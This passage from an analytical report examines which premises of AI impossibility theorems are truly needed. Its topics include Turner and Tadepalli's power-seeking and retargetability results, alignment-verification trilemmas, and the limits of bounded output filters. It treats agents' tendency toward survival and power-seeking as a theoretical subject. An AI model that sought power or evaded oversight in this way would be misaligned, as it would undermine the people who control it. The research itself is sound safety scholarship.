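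Turner and Tadepalli explain the idea with Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost is worth 10 in only two of the six possible orders, so an agent that picks the best ending goes right in the other four. Throughout, "most" means most of the ways to assign the same set of values to the endings. It doesn't measure how likely training is to produce any of these assignments.

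All three premises of this small version of the theorem are necessary. The first witness below comes from Turner and Tadepalli, and the other two were made for this report.

| Premise dropped | Case | How often the agent goes left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the best ending | It always picks the ghost | Always |
| There are more endings on the right | Three different ghosts on the left, one cherry on the right | In 18 of 24 assignments of four different values |
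| Every assignment of the values counts | Only those in which the ghost is worth 10 count | Always |

The second witness shows that the tendency in the theorem is toward the larger set of endings, whatever they are. It is toward survival only because a living agent usually has more possible futures than a dead one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that Turner and colleagues also proved that the tendency doesn't run in the opposite direction when one set of options contains strictly more than a copy of the other.

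The first premise is necessary but much stronger than it has to be. An agent that picks the *worst* ending also goes right in four of the six cases, because the ghost is worth 0 in only two. An agent that picks at random goes right two-thirds of the time. A calculation made for this report shows that an agent that picks at random among the endings worth at least 5 is never more likely to go left than right.

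Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with *retargetability*, which means that changing an agent's settings can change what it chooses. The settings might be the values of the endings, or the reward function that a training process uses. In the simplest version, a single rearrangement of the settings, such as swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry, makes the agent favour the right whenever it previously favoured the left.

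The proof is a counting argument like the one Krakovna and Kramar use for shutdown. Each setting under which the agent favours the left has its own counterpart under which it favours the right, so the agent favours the right under at least as many settings as the left. If n rearrangements produce such counterparts, and never the same one twice, it favours the right under at least n times as many. For an agent that picks the best ending in Pac-Man, n is 2.

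An example made for this report shows that even this premise can be weaker. Suppose an agent compares the ghost only with the cherry when all the values are small, and only with the apple when some are large, and goes left if the ghost is worth more. No single rearrangement redirects it in both situations, but it still goes right in half of the settings. Turner and Tadepalli's more general definition covers this agent because it allows a different rearrangement for each set of values.

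The theorem predicts survival only if we can redirect the agent's choice among final outcomes. Redirecting its first move isn't enough if its choice of move doesn't depend on where the move leads. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the player can start with any of five moves. Suppose only climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive. Then most settings make such an agent choose one of the other four moves and die.

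Some training methods are too weak to be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli explain that DQN, a well-known algorithm, can't train an agent to leave the first room of the game under any of the reward functions they consider, so nobody can redirect the agent to outcomes outside that room. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. If so, avoiding their theorem by using a less retargetable method has a drawback, because developers want to be able to direct the same training method at many tasks.

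Turner and Tadepalli show that making an agent less than optimal is not enough to prevent power-seeking if its choices still depend on the expected utility of outcomes. This had seemed an easier way to avoid the conclusion of the theorem about optimal agents. Trained agents are rarely optimal, so a critic could say that the theorem didn't apply to them, and a designer could hope to avoid power-seeking by building agents that settle for less than the best.

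### Four costs of leaving premises untested

*People may try to avoid a theorem's conclusion by giving up a redundant premise.* The trilemma assumes that no finite set of tests determines how aligned a system is. A developer might try to avoid the trilemma by defining an aligned system as one that passes ten particular tests. By a check made for this report, this works for feed-forward networks, because a verifier can run the ten tests. It fails for architectures that can run any program, because no general method can tell whether such a system will ever finish a test. For those architectures the assumption is redundant, so the trilemma holds without it.

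Agarwal states in one passage that both theorems presuppose the assumption, but in another that the first theorem would hold without it. The ten tests show that the first statement is right for feed-forward networks and the second for architectures that can run any program.

*Theorems may rely on unstated premises.* The assumption about tests is also too weak for Agarwal's proof. The assumption is that, for any finite set of inputs, two systems can give the same outputs on all of them and still have different alignment scores. The proof then assumes, "without loss of generality", that one system is aligned and the other misaligned, which doesn't follow because two systems with different scores can both be aligned.

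This gap allows a counterexample, constructed for this report. Suppose a feed-forward network gets 60 points for answering one specific question correctly, and up to 40 more for the share of other inputs it handles well. A network with at least 60 points counts as aligned. For any finite set of inputs, two networks can agree on all of them and still have different scores, as the assumption requires. But a verifier only has to check the answer to that one question, so it is sound, complete and fast. If P ≠ NP, the trilemma still holds for stricter requirements, such as that the output never leaves a safe range. The trilemma's assumption should be that an aligned system and a misaligned one can agree on any finite set of inputs.

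*Readers may miss ways around the result.* *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that filters with limited resources may be unable to remove every harmful output if training makes such outputs less likely but not impossible. In the paper's experiments, giving the filters more queries reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero. The formal model assumes that a filter chooses among outputs the language model has proposed.

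A filter that replaces every output with a fixed refusal removes all harm without any queries. Such a filter is useless as a product, but it shows that the argument needs a premise about what a filter may return. Melo and colleagues avoid the impossibility in this way, with a filter that replaces a rejected output with a standard one.

*Conclusions may go further than the theorem.* *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) says that its result leaves "no computational escape routes". It calls several approaches to AI safety catastrophic, impossible or self-defeating, including interpretability research and automated safety checking. It rejects two others, constitutional AI and debate, on the grounds that they require universal approximation, which usually means that a family of networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

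That reason is an additional premise, and the paper would have to establish it for each approach. A model that follows a fixed set of rules on a limited range of inputs doesn't need to approximate every continuous function. To show that a theorem has no escape routes, the paper would have to show that the remaining premises still conflict whichever one is dropped, and in a minimal inconsistent set they never do.

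Turner and Tadepalli are more careful. They write that their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power, and they name three cases in which the results don't apply or aren't worrying: the AI shares human interests, it isn't retargetable, or people can redirect only its actions and not the final outcomes. They also acknowledge that a trained agent's goals may not match its reward function. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad asks what such theorems imply about the chance of an existential catastrophe, and treats this as a separate question from whether the theorems are true. Getting from a count of settings to a probability requires premises about which settings developers will choose and what training will produce.

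### Can every limit become a design rule?

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule. For each of sixteen limits, it gives a computable boundary, the penalty for crossing it, and a rule for designers.

The main example is a limit on how many steps a model can reason through accurately. Guo proves that no amount of training can change this limit, and estimates it at 19 to 31 steps for twelve architectures. Systems that use external tools can exceed it, so dropping the premise that the model works alone avoids the limit.

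Guo's treatment of *model collapse* fits the claim well. Models can deteriorate when developers train each generation on the outputs of the last. Guo describes this collapse as inevitable if the new data replace the old, but avoidable if the data accumulate.

A calculation for this report shows how much this premise matters. Suppose the data follow a bell curve, and each generation consists of 100 numbers drawn from a curve fitted to the existing data. If the new numbers replace the old ones, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, because a curve fitted to a sample is slightly too narrow on average. After 1,000 generations, less than 0.01% of the original variance remains. If the developers keep all the old numbers and fit each curve to the whole collection, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original. The rule "keep the old data" comes directly from a witness for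 the premise that new data replace old.

A limit gives a useful design rule only if it has a premise that designers can do without, and not every limit does. Pakhomov and colleagues proved that there is no weakest theory sufficient for Gödel's theorem. A designer can still choose a theory that is too weak for the theorem, such as Presburger arithmetic, but would have to give up multiplication.

Rules for different limits may also interfere with each other. Guo's thesis groups the limits into four areas. It proves a combined result for one of the six pairs of areas, reports obstacles for another, and leaves the other four open. Similarly, as earlier sections explain, an agent with incomplete preferences escapes Thornley's Second Theorem but must then violate one of Schmeidler's premises.

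### Should authors have to supply witnesses?

Many witnesses are trivial. A group that is always indifferent violates Weak Pareto, and nobody would build an agent that always runs into the ghost. *Axioms and internal rigidity of spectral duality structures* (2026), a pure mathematics paper, has an extreme case. Its first axiom requires a certain set to be finite and non-empty, and the witness is an empty structure. The paper calls excluding this structure a convention, and warns that showing an axiom to be independent doesn't reveal what the axiom is for.

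A trivial witness can still be informative. If a premise has only trivial witnesses, giving it up won't lead to a good design, as Tang and Lin found when they listed every rule that satisfies Independence without Weak Pareto. Searching for witnesses can also show that a premise is redundant, as in the paper on spectral duality structures, where the requirement that the set be finite turned out to follow from another axiom. A witness can also suggest a better premise. The agent that always runs into the ghost does this, because it favours the ghost and no change of settings can redirect it.

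Authors also have good reasons to include redundant premises. Endriss and Schmidtlein point out that an axiom in social choice theory is something obviously desirable, and readers may want to see all the desirable properties on the list. The usual definition of distance says that distances are never negative, that only identical points are at distance 0, that the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *Four redundant axiomatics* (2023) reduces these to three conditions:

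- If d(x, y) = 0, then x = y.
- d(x, x) = 0.
- d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(y, z).

Setting z = x in the third condition gives d(x, y) ≤ d(y, x), and exchanging x and y gives the reverse inequality, so the distance is the same in both directions. Setting y = x gives 0 ≤ 2d(x, z), so distances are never negative. A student would learn more from the longer list, although the shorter one is elegant.

An author can have both by keeping the longer list and marking the conditions that follow from others, as the paper on giving does. This marking matters more for an impossibility theorem than for a definition, because readers of the theorem are looking for a condition to give up.

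Some premises don't have witnesses in the ordinary sense. The hardness assumptions behind the backdoor theorems are either true or false, and nobody knows which. Other premises have witnesses only if one accepts an additional principle, such as the premise in Arrow's theorem that there are finitely many voters. Requiring a witness for every premise would therefore be too strict. A more reasonable rule would ask authors to say, for each premise, whether they have a witness, have proved the premise redundant, or don't know. "Don't know" would help later researchers, who now have to guess whether anyone has checked.

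A power-seeking theorem can serve as a warning even if its premises are stronger than necessary, because the danger is real for any system that satisfies them. This justifies publishing such a theorem before anyone has analysed its premises. But needlessly strong premises make the warning cover too few systems. The theorem about optimal agents didn't apply to suboptimal ones, which include nearly all trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli extended the warning to many of them by asking whether the proof needed optimality.
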